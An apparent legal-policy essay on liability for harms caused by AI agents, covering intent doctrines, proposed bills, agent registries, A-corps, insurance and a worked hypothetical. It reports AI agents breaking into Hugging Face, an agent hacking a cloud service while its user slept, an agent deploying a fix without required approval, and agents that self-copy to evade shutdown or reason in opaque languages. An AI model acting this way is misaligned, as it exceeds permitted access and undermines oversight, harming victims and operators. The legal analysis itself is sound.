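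LASST alleges willful blindness, which is another substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant both to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Weak monitoring would not be enough by itself. An email showing that a manager rejected a monitoring tool because of what it might find would be much stronger evidence for LASST.

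Congress can also create crimes that require no guilty knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was convicted and fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to do so. A similar offence for dangerous AI testing would avoid most of the arguments about intent. It would also mean convicting people who meant no harm, which courts tolerate more easily when the penalty is a small fine than when it is prison.

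### Intent without a mind

Daniel Gervais and John Nay offer a functional account of intent, which considers how software behaves and leaves aside whether it has a mind. Under this account, an agent intends a result if it picks its actions because they lead to that result and changes its approach when something gets in the way.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably meet this test, because they went there expecting to find answers and kept going for more than two days. An agent that follows a broken link into someone's private folder would not meet it, even though it also lacked permission to be there. Courts could therefore use a functional test to separate a break-in from an accident, which is much of what the intent requirement does for human defendants.

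Functional intent would not settle who should be held responsible. A court could find that the agents intended to get into Hugging Face without finding that OpenAI did. Another rule would have to attribute the agents' intent to their operator, as the 1909 rule attributes employees' intent to their employer, and no American court appears to have adopted one. Without such a rule, functional intent might even help a company blame its software.

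Proof could also become harder. The best evidence of an agent's purpose is often the reasoning it writes down as it works. 葉 reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same Senate hearing that within 12 months models might develop a language people cannot understand. If agents reasoned in such a language, courts would have to infer purpose from actions alone, as they already do with burglars who refuse to talk, but an agent's motives are harder to guess than a burglar's.

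### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI agents to refuse illegal orders, an idea they call law-following AI. O'Keefe (2025) admits in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so at present an AI agent, like a cow, has no legal duties to follow.

O'Keefe proposes that the law make agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. An agent that broke into Hugging Face would then itself have broken the law. The main alternative, which O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This would be easier to adopt because it requires no new legal category, and it matches what people usually mean when they say an AI committed a crime.

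O'Keefe prefers real duties partly because comparisons with humans may stop making sense. Agents might soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. A judge would then have to consider how the law would treat a human who did things no human can do. The Fictive Approach also fails for any future law that applies only to AI, since a human could never break it. These are reasonable worries about the future, but they matter less for the incidents of 2026, because a judge can still recognise a burglary when hundreds of agents commit it together.

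The strongest practical argument for giving agents legal duties concerns vicarious liability, which requires the worker to have done something wrong. If agents had legal duties, an agent's break-in could count as a wrong, and its operator could be liable for it as an employer is for a worker's wrong. The hospital in the earlier example could then recover its $400,000 from the careful laboratory without proving that any human was at fault. O'Keefe accepts that courts could reach the same result with the Fictive Approach, provided they also changed the rules of vicarious liability.

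A legislature could reach the same result more directly by making the operator liable for whatever its agent does. A legal duty has little effect on software that cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so in practice the operator would bear the consequences. O'Keefe's scheme would also need some version of functional intent, because many laws that agents might break require a particular state of mind. O'Keefe suggests that courts may need new doctrines for this.

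Law-following AI is also supposed to prevent crimes by training agents to refuse to commit them. That could help with an agent that a travel company runs, but it might not have helped at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and training to obey the law could be one of the safeguards a laboratory removes to see what a model can do.

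### The White House prefers lawsuits

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law will keep AI companies careful. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers liability to new rules.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force nonetheless told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The warning may influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but a victim cannot sue a company for ignoring it.

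Lawsuits deter companies only when the victims can win them. If Weil is right, nobody would be liable in some cases, and in those cases the administration's policy provides no deterrent. Bessent's principle is stricter than current law because creators who were liable for everything they built would have to pay even when they had been careful, which they usually don't have to do now. Congress would have to pass a law to put the principle into effect.

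### A bill for hackers and a bill for victims

Two proposals in Congress would do something like that. By 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), which would amend the CFAA. Hawley had called for such rules at the Senate hearing the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this stance as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

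Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act the following week. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Operators and developers | Developers |
| Fault required of an operator | Knowing that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | Not covered |
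| Fault required of a developer | Failing to use reasonable safeguards, when it knew or should have known that the agent could hack | None; it is liable even if it took reasonable care |
| Type of harm | Hacking | Harm from AI systems more broadly |
| Consequences | Criminal and civil liability | Damages for the people harmed |

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the careful laboratory would owe nothing because it had reasonable safeguards, whereas Trahan's draft would require it to compensate the hospital. Only Trahan's draft would therefore close Weil's gap for victims. Weil would presumably approve, since he has argued for strict liability in his work on dangerous AI.

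The Hawley-Murphy bill would do more about punishment. It would let prosecutors act against a developer that was careless about its model's hacking skills, without proving that anyone wanted a break-in. According to 葉, the US and state attorneys general could all bring cases, so Bonta could have used the bill against OpenAI had it been law. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Prison is a severe penalty under a standard as low as "should have known", and courts may read the bill narrowly if it passes. A defendant would certainly argue that its safeguards were reasonable by industry standards at the time.

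OpenAI was both developer and operator at Hugging Face, so prosecutors could have chosen the easier standard. The difference between the standards matters more when the developer and operator are separate companies. Suppose the travel company buys its booking agent from a laboratory, and the agent breaks into a hotel chain's customer accounts to find cheaper rooms. The travel company could be liable under the Hawley-Murphy bill if it had seen the agent do this before and kept it running. If this was the first time, only the laboratory might be liable.

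An operator would therefore be safer under the bill if it knew less about its agent. A travel company that read the logs every week might learn that the agent had been guessing passwords, and would then have to stop it or risk prosecution. A competitor that never read its logs could truthfully say it did not know. An operator that avoided the logs on purpose could still be liable for willful blindness, but one that was just lazy could not. Congress could fix this by holding operators to the "should have known" standard too.

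Trahan's draft has the opposite weakness, because it would leave out the travel company, which chose the agent's permissions and could have limited them. Developers are often better placed to stop a model from hacking at all, and they usually have more money. But if an operator switched off the laboratory's safeguards to make the agent faster, it would be strange for the laboratory to bear the whole loss. A fair law would at least let the laboratory recover part of it from the operator.

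Neither proposal has much time left. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

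## How can operators be traced and made to pay?

Even if Congress made operators liable for everything their agents do, some victims would get nothing because they couldn't identify the operator or the operator couldn't pay. The agents that attacked Hugging Face turned out to belong to OpenAI, which can afford to pay. But if a travel company's agent cancels a stranger's hotel booking, the stranger may never learn that the agent did it.

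An operator with little money is also less likely to be careful. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes what Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, in which liability deters people only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and a $5,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save victims an average of $10,000 a year. But an operator with $50,000 in assets would save only $250 a year in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution.

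### When nobody knows whose agent it was

Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, sorts agents by whether a victim can identify the companies behind them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* describes her three categories, and the table adds examples.

| Who is behind the agent | Example | The victim's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One firm builds and runs it | OpenAI's tests that led to the Hugging Face attack | Proving fault |
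| The developer and operator are separate but known | The travel company's booking agent, built on a laboratory's model | Showing which company failed |
| Nobody can identify a developer or operator | An abandoned agent that pays for its own servers | Finding anyone to sue |

Rajagopalan tests each category against agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability and enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for harm that its activities typically cause. All five fail when both developer and operator are missing. Agency law needs a principal, product liability needs a manufacturer, and even strict liability needs a defendant. Stricter liability therefore does nothing for the victim of an untraceable agent. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, thinks corporate liability can deal with OpenAI but likewise does not cover agents with no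 owner.

An operator can be hard to trace or to collect money from for several reasons. According to Pearson, some people release agents on purpose, and some platforms offer agents that have no activity logs or off switch and that copy themselves when someone tries to stop them. An operator may die, or live in a country whose courts won't help. It may also be a shell company, which is easy to find but has no money to pay.

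Victims will often know something about who was responsible. If an anonymous operator runs a freely downloadable model, for example, the victim may be able to identify the laboratory that trained it. But a claim against the laboratory would be difficult if the operator had retrained the model or merged it with another one.

### Rajagopalan's six layers

Some writers propose making the agent itself a legal person. Rajagopalan replies that companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Personhood alone would let a victim name the agent in a lawsuit, but the agent would have no representative and no assets to pay damages.

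She instead proposes six layers of regulation, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (trucking and bus companies). The table sketches how each layer could work for agents and gives a close parallel from one of those industries.

| Layer | How it could work for agents | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A register records who stands behind the agent | National aircraft registers |
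| Identification | The agent presents its identifier whenever it acts | Drones that broadcast an identity signal in flight |
| Verification | Someone checks that the identifier and the registered details are genuine | Port inspections of a ship's papers |
| Financial responsibility | The operator shows that it has money or insurance in proportion to what the agent may do | American trucking firms' compulsory cover, from $750,000 for ordinary freight to $5 million for the most dangerous cargo |
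| Lifecycle traceability | Records follow the agent when someone changes, copies or transfers it | Aircraft maintenance records |
| Suspension | An authority can stop the agent | California's suspension of Cruise's driverless car permits in 2023 |

With all six in place, the hotel's system would ask for an identifier before it accepted a cancellation. The stranger could trace that identifier to the travel company, and an insurer would pay if the company had gone bankrupt.

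The obvious problem is an agent that never registers. Rajagopalan, borrowing from maritime law, would treat such an agent as a "stateless vessel", presumptively unlawful, which any compliant provider may refuse to serve. Pearson would start with companies that rent out computing power, because an agent cannot run without it. Another option is to make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does.

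None of this would stop an agent that uses stolen credentials or runs on its operator's own hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Pearson accepts that registration would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. It would still help, because ordinary companies' agents can cause plenty of accidents, and the victims need to know who the operator is.

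Suspension also works less well against agents that copy themselves. Pearson compares an imperfect off switch to an antibiotic that kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. This problem matters less for a travel company's booking agent, because the company has no reason to hide the agent.

### Identifying an agent without exposing its customers

A public register of every agent and its activities could reveal a lot about companies and their customers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private system, which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026. Each agent would carry a code that works like a licence plate. A website could confirm that a person or company was responsible for the agent without learning who. A third-party registry would hold the details and could disclose the most sensitive ones only through a legal process after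 the agent had caused harm.

The checks would get stricter as the risk rises. An agent comparing prices might not have to show anything, while one opening a bank account might have to prove its authority and name its principal. The registry would also have to track agents that are copied or merged, including those that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start without new legislation. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, similarly thinks that for agents that make payments, the task is mainly to turn established legal principles into technical practice rather than to create new law. The technical part may be manageable, but a shop that wants more sales has little reason to turn away unregistered agents unless the law requires it.

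*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes linking every registered agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would then check each of the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms. Such a registry would need a rule for outdated entries, because someone harmed by an agent might trace it to a travel company that says it sold the agent a week earlier. A sensible rule would presume that the registered person was responsible unless they proved that someone else had taken control. French courts use a similar presumption when deciding who is the keeper of a thing.

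### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other developers' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude had approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist.

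Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would connect an agent's acts to an owner in four steps:

1. The owners form the company and disclose who they are. They receive a secure digital certificate that identifies the company.
2. They give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents.
3. The agents present the certificate whenever they sign a contract or spend the company's money. Without it, the company has legally done nothing.
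4. Someone with a complaint looks up the certificate in a public registry and finds the company and its owners.

An A-corp could own property and pay damages. As in an ordinary company, the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though they could be personally liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect the prospect of damages to influence the agents, because an agent needs computing power to achieve almost any goal. An AI manager would therefore have a reason to protect the company's assets, even if it did not care about the law.

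The system should work better for contracts than for accidents, because a payment requires the certificate, while an agent can break into a computer without presenting one. Pearson similarly argues that an agent could use its A-corp for respectable business and act outside it when it did not want to be traced. The A-corp also needs a human owner, so it does not by itself solve the problem of agents without one.

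Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets could be used to pay for harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a later summary of the A-corp proposal, welcomes the idea but finds the bill incomplete because it provides no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent was responsible. Hadfield and colleagues report a similar proposal in Delaware.

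In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose any personhood for advanced AI systems, including as machine corporations. They recommend registration and control by natural persons, among other measures, and a legislature could adopt both without creating a new kind of company.

### Many companies with little money

Owners could abuse the A-corp's limit on their losses. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many of them and leave very little money in each (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

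Suppose the travel company has $1 million and runs 100 agents. If it puts each agent in its own A-corp with $10,000, and one of them causes a $500,000 loss, the victim can collect only $10,000. If the company had kept the money together, the victim would have collected the full $500,000.

American courts faced this problem in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), after a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The man behind the taxi business had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum required insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable, and suggested that the legislature could require more insurance if $10,000 was too little.

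Arbel and colleagues reply that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, because that would disrupt its business. Pearson doubts that the same concern would deter an agent with no such internal operations to disrupt. Zucca would combine the liability of all companies under common control, so the travel company's victim could collect from the whole $1 million. Any workable A-corp probably needs this rule and reliable information about ownership.

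### Limited liability as a reward for registering

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes using limited liability to persuade operators to register their agents. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would record more about the agent and give its operator legal protections. For full registration, the operator would also have to post a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a fixed sum, and accept a set procedure for resolving disputes. Courts could remove the protection from operators that abused it, just as they sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and make its owners pay.

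Capping operators' liability in exchange for registration could leave some victims worse off. Suppose a travel company has $5 million and its agent causes a $300,000 loss. If the company was careless, it is currently liable for the full amount. If registration capped its liability at $100,000, the victim could find the company more easily but would recover $200,000 less. A cap is therefore easier to justify for operators that victims could not otherwise find, or that have little money anyway.

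Werbach expects that registration will give insurers the information they need and that cheaper insurance will lead more operators to register, without a government mandate. That might work for companies that want customers' trust, but the most careless operators would have the least reason to register.

### Putting an ownerless agent up for sale

Fagan would let a new party claim an agent that nobody can trace, but few people would want one that came with debts to its victims. Maritime law has a possible compromise. When a court sells a ship it has arrested, the buyer generally takes it free of old claims, and the claimants share the proceeds. If a court sold an abandoned newsletter agent for $10,000 and people the agent had defamed were owed $50,000, they would get 20 cents on the dollar and the buyer would owe them nothing. This would work only if the agent had something a buyer could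 not copy, such as subscribers or money in an account.

A different proposal would bring ownerless agents into the system without selling them. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises a paper that extends the canine framework. An agent with a known principal would wear a "digital collar" identifying the principal and describing the agent's capabilities. An agent without an identifiable principal could incorporate, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and his co-authors think some of these agents might incorporate voluntarily to get access. Pearson points out a paradox in such schemes, because unless someone lends it the money, an agent must earn its capital outside the system before the system will admit it.

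### What insurers cover and exclude

An operator's ordinary insurance may not cover losses its agent causes. In the United States, a general liability policy typically covers injury, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as defamation. It would not normally pay for the stranger's hotel room, because that loss is purely financial. The travel company would need an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services.

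Insurers have begun to exclude AI from both kinds of policy. Verisk, whose ISO division drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and defamation claims that arise from generative AI. It defines generative AI to include systems that can create responses or code, so it would probably apply to most agents built on language models. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It excludes claims based on any "actual or alleged use" of AI. If the travel company's policy contained that clause, the company would have to pay for the stranger's room itself.

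Some insurers sell separate cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It might not cover a single disastrous mistake by an agent that otherwise performs as expected, the risk many operators worry about most.

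### Should insurance be compulsory?

Pearson compares agents with cars. The law requires drivers to buy insurance because they can't all be expected to have enough cash to pay for a five-car pile-up. The European Parliament's abandoned 2020 proposal would have required insurance for high-risk AI. An insurer can also do some of a regulator's work, because its own money is at stake. It might charge an operator more for letting an agent delete live data, or refuse to cover an operator that keeps no separate backups.

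But an insurer can't set a fair premium without knowing how often agents cause losses. Suppose it has watched 1,000 similar agents for a year and seen five losses of $100,000 each. The best estimate of the yearly risk is 0.5%, but with so few losses the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The fair premium per agent, before expenses, could therefore be anywhere from about $200 to $1,200. More data would normally narrow the range, but developers replace their models so often that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

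Operators may also be less careful once they have insurance. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay part of each loss and by raising premiums after a claim. Pearson warns that an agent that can change its identity could leave a bad record behind, so insurance depends on reliable registration.

Correlated failures are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $1 million, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2%. If all the agents use the same model and a single defect causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average cost is the same, but a $100 million loss would probably bankrupt the insurer.

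Ordinary capital rules for insurers may not solve this. EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the shared defect had only a 0.4% chance of appearing each year, it would be too rare to affect that calculation, so helping to prevent it would not lower the insurer's capital requirement. Zucca warns that such rules can offer almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

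He would therefore make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. If a defect caused $100 million of harm and the operators could pay only $20 million, the developer should pay nearly all of the remaining $80 million. By comparison, a bank that packages loans into securities typically has to keep only 5% of the risk, which would be $4 million of that $80 million.

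Compulsory insurance makes the most sense for agents that can move other people's money, delete their data or control machinery. Lawmakers could require a fixed amount of cover for each of these powers, as the United States does for trucking, and leave the developer responsible for defects shared by many operators' agents. Requiring every operator to insure every possible loss would be premature, and insurers might refuse to sell the policies.

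Insurance for known operators would not help the victim of an untraceable agent. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, set up in the 1940s and funded by a levy on motor insurers, compensates victims of uninsured drivers and untraced hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay people who would otherwise get nothing. However, careful operators would pay for the harm reckless ones cause, and the fund would need evidence that an agent caused the loss, which is much harder to establish than that a car hit someone.

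## How would the three frameworks decide one accident?

Registers and insurance help a victim only if some rule requires a company to pay. The hypothetical accident below shows how each rule applies when the companies involved are all known and can pay.

A packaging distributor runs a purchasing agent, which it licenses from the developer that trained the underlying model. Its standing instructions tell the agent to spend up to $50,000. The distributor has registered the agent as its buyer on a supplier's ordering site without mentioning the limit, and has connected it to the warehouse software so that it can make room for deliveries. One night the agent finds a bulk discount and does the following:

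- It signs an order for $180,000 of cardboard.
- It deletes stock records that look like old duplicates. They belong to a wholesaler that uses the same warehouse software but has no contract with the distributor. The wholesaler cannot fill its orders and loses $90,000 in trade.
- It speeds up a conveyor to clear some shelves. In the morning a box flies off the belt and hits a customer visiting the warehouse, whose injuries come to $400,000.

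American law applies unless another country is mentioned. Courts have hardly begun to decide cases like this, so several of the answers are predictions.

### The $180,000 order

The supplier has a good claim against the distributor under agency law. Under the uniform act on electronic transactions (Minnesota's version is *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), the distributor can't object that no human reviewed the order. The supplier can then rely on apparent authority, because the distributor registered the agent as its buyer. The private limit doesn't matter if the supplier never knew about it.

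The distributor's best defence is that the supplier should have been suspicious. If the agent had never spent more than $20,000 before and was now buying six years' worth of cardboard, a sensible supplier would have called to check. The distributor could also argue that the order was an obvious mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about trading programs, the majority looked at what the programmer knew. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 Singapore lawyers, notes that the minority instead asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen a gross error. That test suits an AI agent better, since no programmer chose the order, but businesses would find it harder to know which deals will stand.

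The $180,000 is the price of the cardboard, not the supplier's loss. If the distributor refuses delivery and the supplier resells the cardboard for $150,000, the supplier can normally claim the $30,000 difference and its extra costs.

The property framework barely covers promises. Its closest rule is the Roman rule that limited a master's debt to the fund a slave managed. If a legislature revived that rule and the agent's fund held $50,000, a supplier that had delivered the cardboard and could not get it back might lose $130,000. Product liability excludes purely financial losses, so the distributor would need a contract claim to recover anything from the developer.

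### The deleted records

The wholesaler is worse off than the supplier because it has no contract with the distributor and no injury. Its best claim against the distributor is negligence, for giving a purchasing agent the power to delete other companies' records.

Even if the distributor was careless, a court might treat the $90,000 as a purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost after a huge gas leak, because it had not damaged their property. The wholesaler can reply that the data the agent destroyed was its property. American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, so the result may depend on the state.

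IMDA works through a similar invented case. Alice asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her card details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, causing more downtime and exposing other customers' data. The lawyers agreed that harm to the cloud company and its customers was foreseeable. But they doubted that the company providing the assistant had a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty of care, since it might then owe one to everyone. The wholesaler has a better argument for a duty of care, because the distributor connected its agent to software it knew other businesses used.

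The paper also considers *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, landowners are strictly liable if they bring something dangerous onto their land and it escapes. Some of the lawyers compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to an escape, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous. The comparison fits this accident poorly because the agent used access that the distributor had given it and didn't escape from anything.

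Vicarious liability would help the wholesaler, but it requires a wrong by the worker, and software cannot commit one. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that the law also makes principals liable for carelessly choosing or supervising whoever works for them. The wholesaler could argue that the distributor never checked what its agent was deleting. That would in substance be an ordinary negligence claim, and the argument about financial loss would still apply.

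The company that sells the warehouse software is another possible defendant, since it let one customer's agent delete another customer's records. The wholesaler has a contract with that company, but the contract may well limit what the wholesaler can claim.

### The injured visitor

The visitor has a much easier case. A business that controls a building must take reasonable care to keep its customers safe there. Courts already apply this part of the property framework, and it does not depend on how the law treats software. The visitor has to show that a careful distributor would have done more, such as limiting the conveyor's speed.

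The visitor may not need to explain what went wrong inside the agent. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a man in the street, and he could not show why it fell. The court treated the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people are careful. American courts have a similar rule when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The distributor would reply that the developer also had some control over the agent.

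To claim against the developer under product liability, the visitor must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. The visitor must then propose a reasonable alternative design, perhaps one that asks for confirmation before changing a machine's settings. The developer's strongest defence is that it sold a purchasing agent and the distributor connected it to a conveyor. A visitor in the European Union could skip the arguments over whether the agent is a product and whether it could have been designed differently.

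English law might treat an injured warehouse worker better than an injured customer. An employer has a "non-delegable" duty to provide a safe system of work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the expert group behind the 2026 statement on AI liability, thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes, even if it used the system carefully.

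### The answers compared

In the table, "settled" means courts or statutes already provide the answer, "extension" means a court could plausibly reach the answer from existing law, and "proposal" means the answer would need a new rule.

| Loss | Framework | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Strongest defence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Property | Distributor, up to the agent's fund | The agent made the deal while managing the fund | The fund is empty | Proposal |
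| Order | Agency | Distributor | The distributor made the agent look authorised | The order was too strange to trust | Extension |
| Order | Product | Nobody | – | The loss is purely financial | Settled |
| Records | Property | Distributor, as keeper | The distributor controlled the agent, which caused the loss | Keeper rules do not cover software | Proposal |
| Records | Agency | Distributor, as if it were an employer | A person who did the same would have been careless | Software cannot commit a legal wrong | Proposal |
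| Records | Product | Probably nobody | – | The loss is a business's lost trade | Settled in the EU, likely in the US |
| Injury | Property | Distributor, as occupier of the warehouse | It did not take reasonable care | It took every sensible precaution | Settled |
| Injury | Agency | Distributor, as if it were an employer | A person who chose that speed would have been careless | Software cannot commit a legal wrong | Proposal |
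| Injury | Product | Developer | A defect in the agent caused the injury | The distributor misused the agent | Extension in the US, settled in the EU |

Under settled American law, the only claim that would compensate a victim is the visitor's negligence claim against the distributor as occupier.

### Dividing the $400,000

If both companies are liable to the visitor, an American jury will usually assign each a percentage of the blame. Juries have divided fault this way in equipment cases for decades. In *Safeway v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart had injured a customer, and the jury put 80% of the fault on the supermarket and 20% on the cart's maker. California's Supreme Court approved this kind of division even though the maker was held strictly liable, without any finding that it had been careless.

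In a more recent example, from 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles per hour while looking for his phone, with the car's partly automated driving system, Autopilot, engaged. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found that the car was defective and held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. CBT News reports that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages and that McGee had already settled. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed.

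McGee and the distributor both misused a system that someone else had built. But McGee was at the wheel with his foot on the accelerator, whereas nobody at the distributor was watching the agent. That could count against the distributor for failing to supervise, or against the developer for selling an agent that people would leave unsupervised.

A jury could reasonably assign 60% of the responsibility for the conveyor accident to the distributor and 40% to the developer. The distributor would then owe $240,000 and the developer $160,000. The distributor gave a purchasing agent control of machinery, set no maximum speed and let a customer stand near the belt. The developer released an agent that changed a machine's settings without anyone's approval. Another jury could easily choose 75% and 25%, because no formula turns these facts into percentages.

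The developer would use arguments like those in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. The brief argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because a reckless customer can misuse it. It also says that courts must judge a 2019 car by what was possible in 2019, and that extra safety features have drawbacks, such as automatic brakes that stop for hazards that aren't there. The developer could likewise argue that people may stop reading constant requests for confirmation. That argument is fair for routine purchases but weak for moving machinery, where requests should be rare.

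The visitor might struggle to prove that either company's failure would have caused the injury on its own. English law sometimes relaxes this requirement when several parties have each broken a duty of care and contributed to the same harm. Mishcon de Reya explains that it can then be enough to show that a party "materially contributed to the damage". It adds that the taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply this rule to AI.

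The licence may change how the companies split the $400,000. If it requires the distributor to cover claims against the developer, and a court enforces that clause, the distributor pays the full amount. The visitor never signed the licence, so it cannot reduce what the visitor receives. Gabison and Xian favour letting developers and their customers divide risk by contract once the law has made clear who would otherwise be liable. That works best between companies with similar bargaining power, because a small distributor would probably have to accept the developer's terms.

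More agents would make the percentages harder to choose. Srinivasan (2026) observes that most discussion of AI liability assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, as does California's ban on the autonomy defence. If the conveyor's manufacturer ran its own agent and that agent had approved the new speed, the jury would have to assess the manufacturer too.

### If large orders needed approval

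Suppose the distributor had required a manager to approve any order above $50,000. The effect depends on how it did so:

- If the supplier's site refused large orders without a manager's code, there would be no order.
- If the distributor had told the supplier about the rule, the supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent was free to sign, and would probably lose.
- If the rule appeared only in the agent's instructions, the supplier's claim would be as strong as before.

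Agents sometimes get round approval rules. A lawyer in IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent put the fix into the live system without him. In the invented case about Alice, the agent's written reasoning shows that it would have asked her before hacking the cloud service, but she was asleep and the class was filling up. A log like that would help the distributor show that clearer instructions would have made no difference. It would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

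The approval rule would not have protected the wholesaler or the visitor, because it is based on price and neither deleting records nor speeding up a conveyor costs anything.

### If the model had a known flaw

Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes runs machinery at full speed to finish quickly. If the developer had not disclosed this, a jury might assign it 75% of the blame, and it would owe $300,000 of the visitor's loss. If the developer had told the distributor plainly and the distributor had connected the conveyor anyway, the developer's share might fall to 15%, or $60,000.

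A warning would have to be specific to have that effect. IMDA notes that when an agent can do almost anything, it is hard to decide which risks to mention beyond a general statement that it may be unpredictable. Yao compares such warnings to those for prescription drugs, where an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. The distributor would be in the doctor's position.

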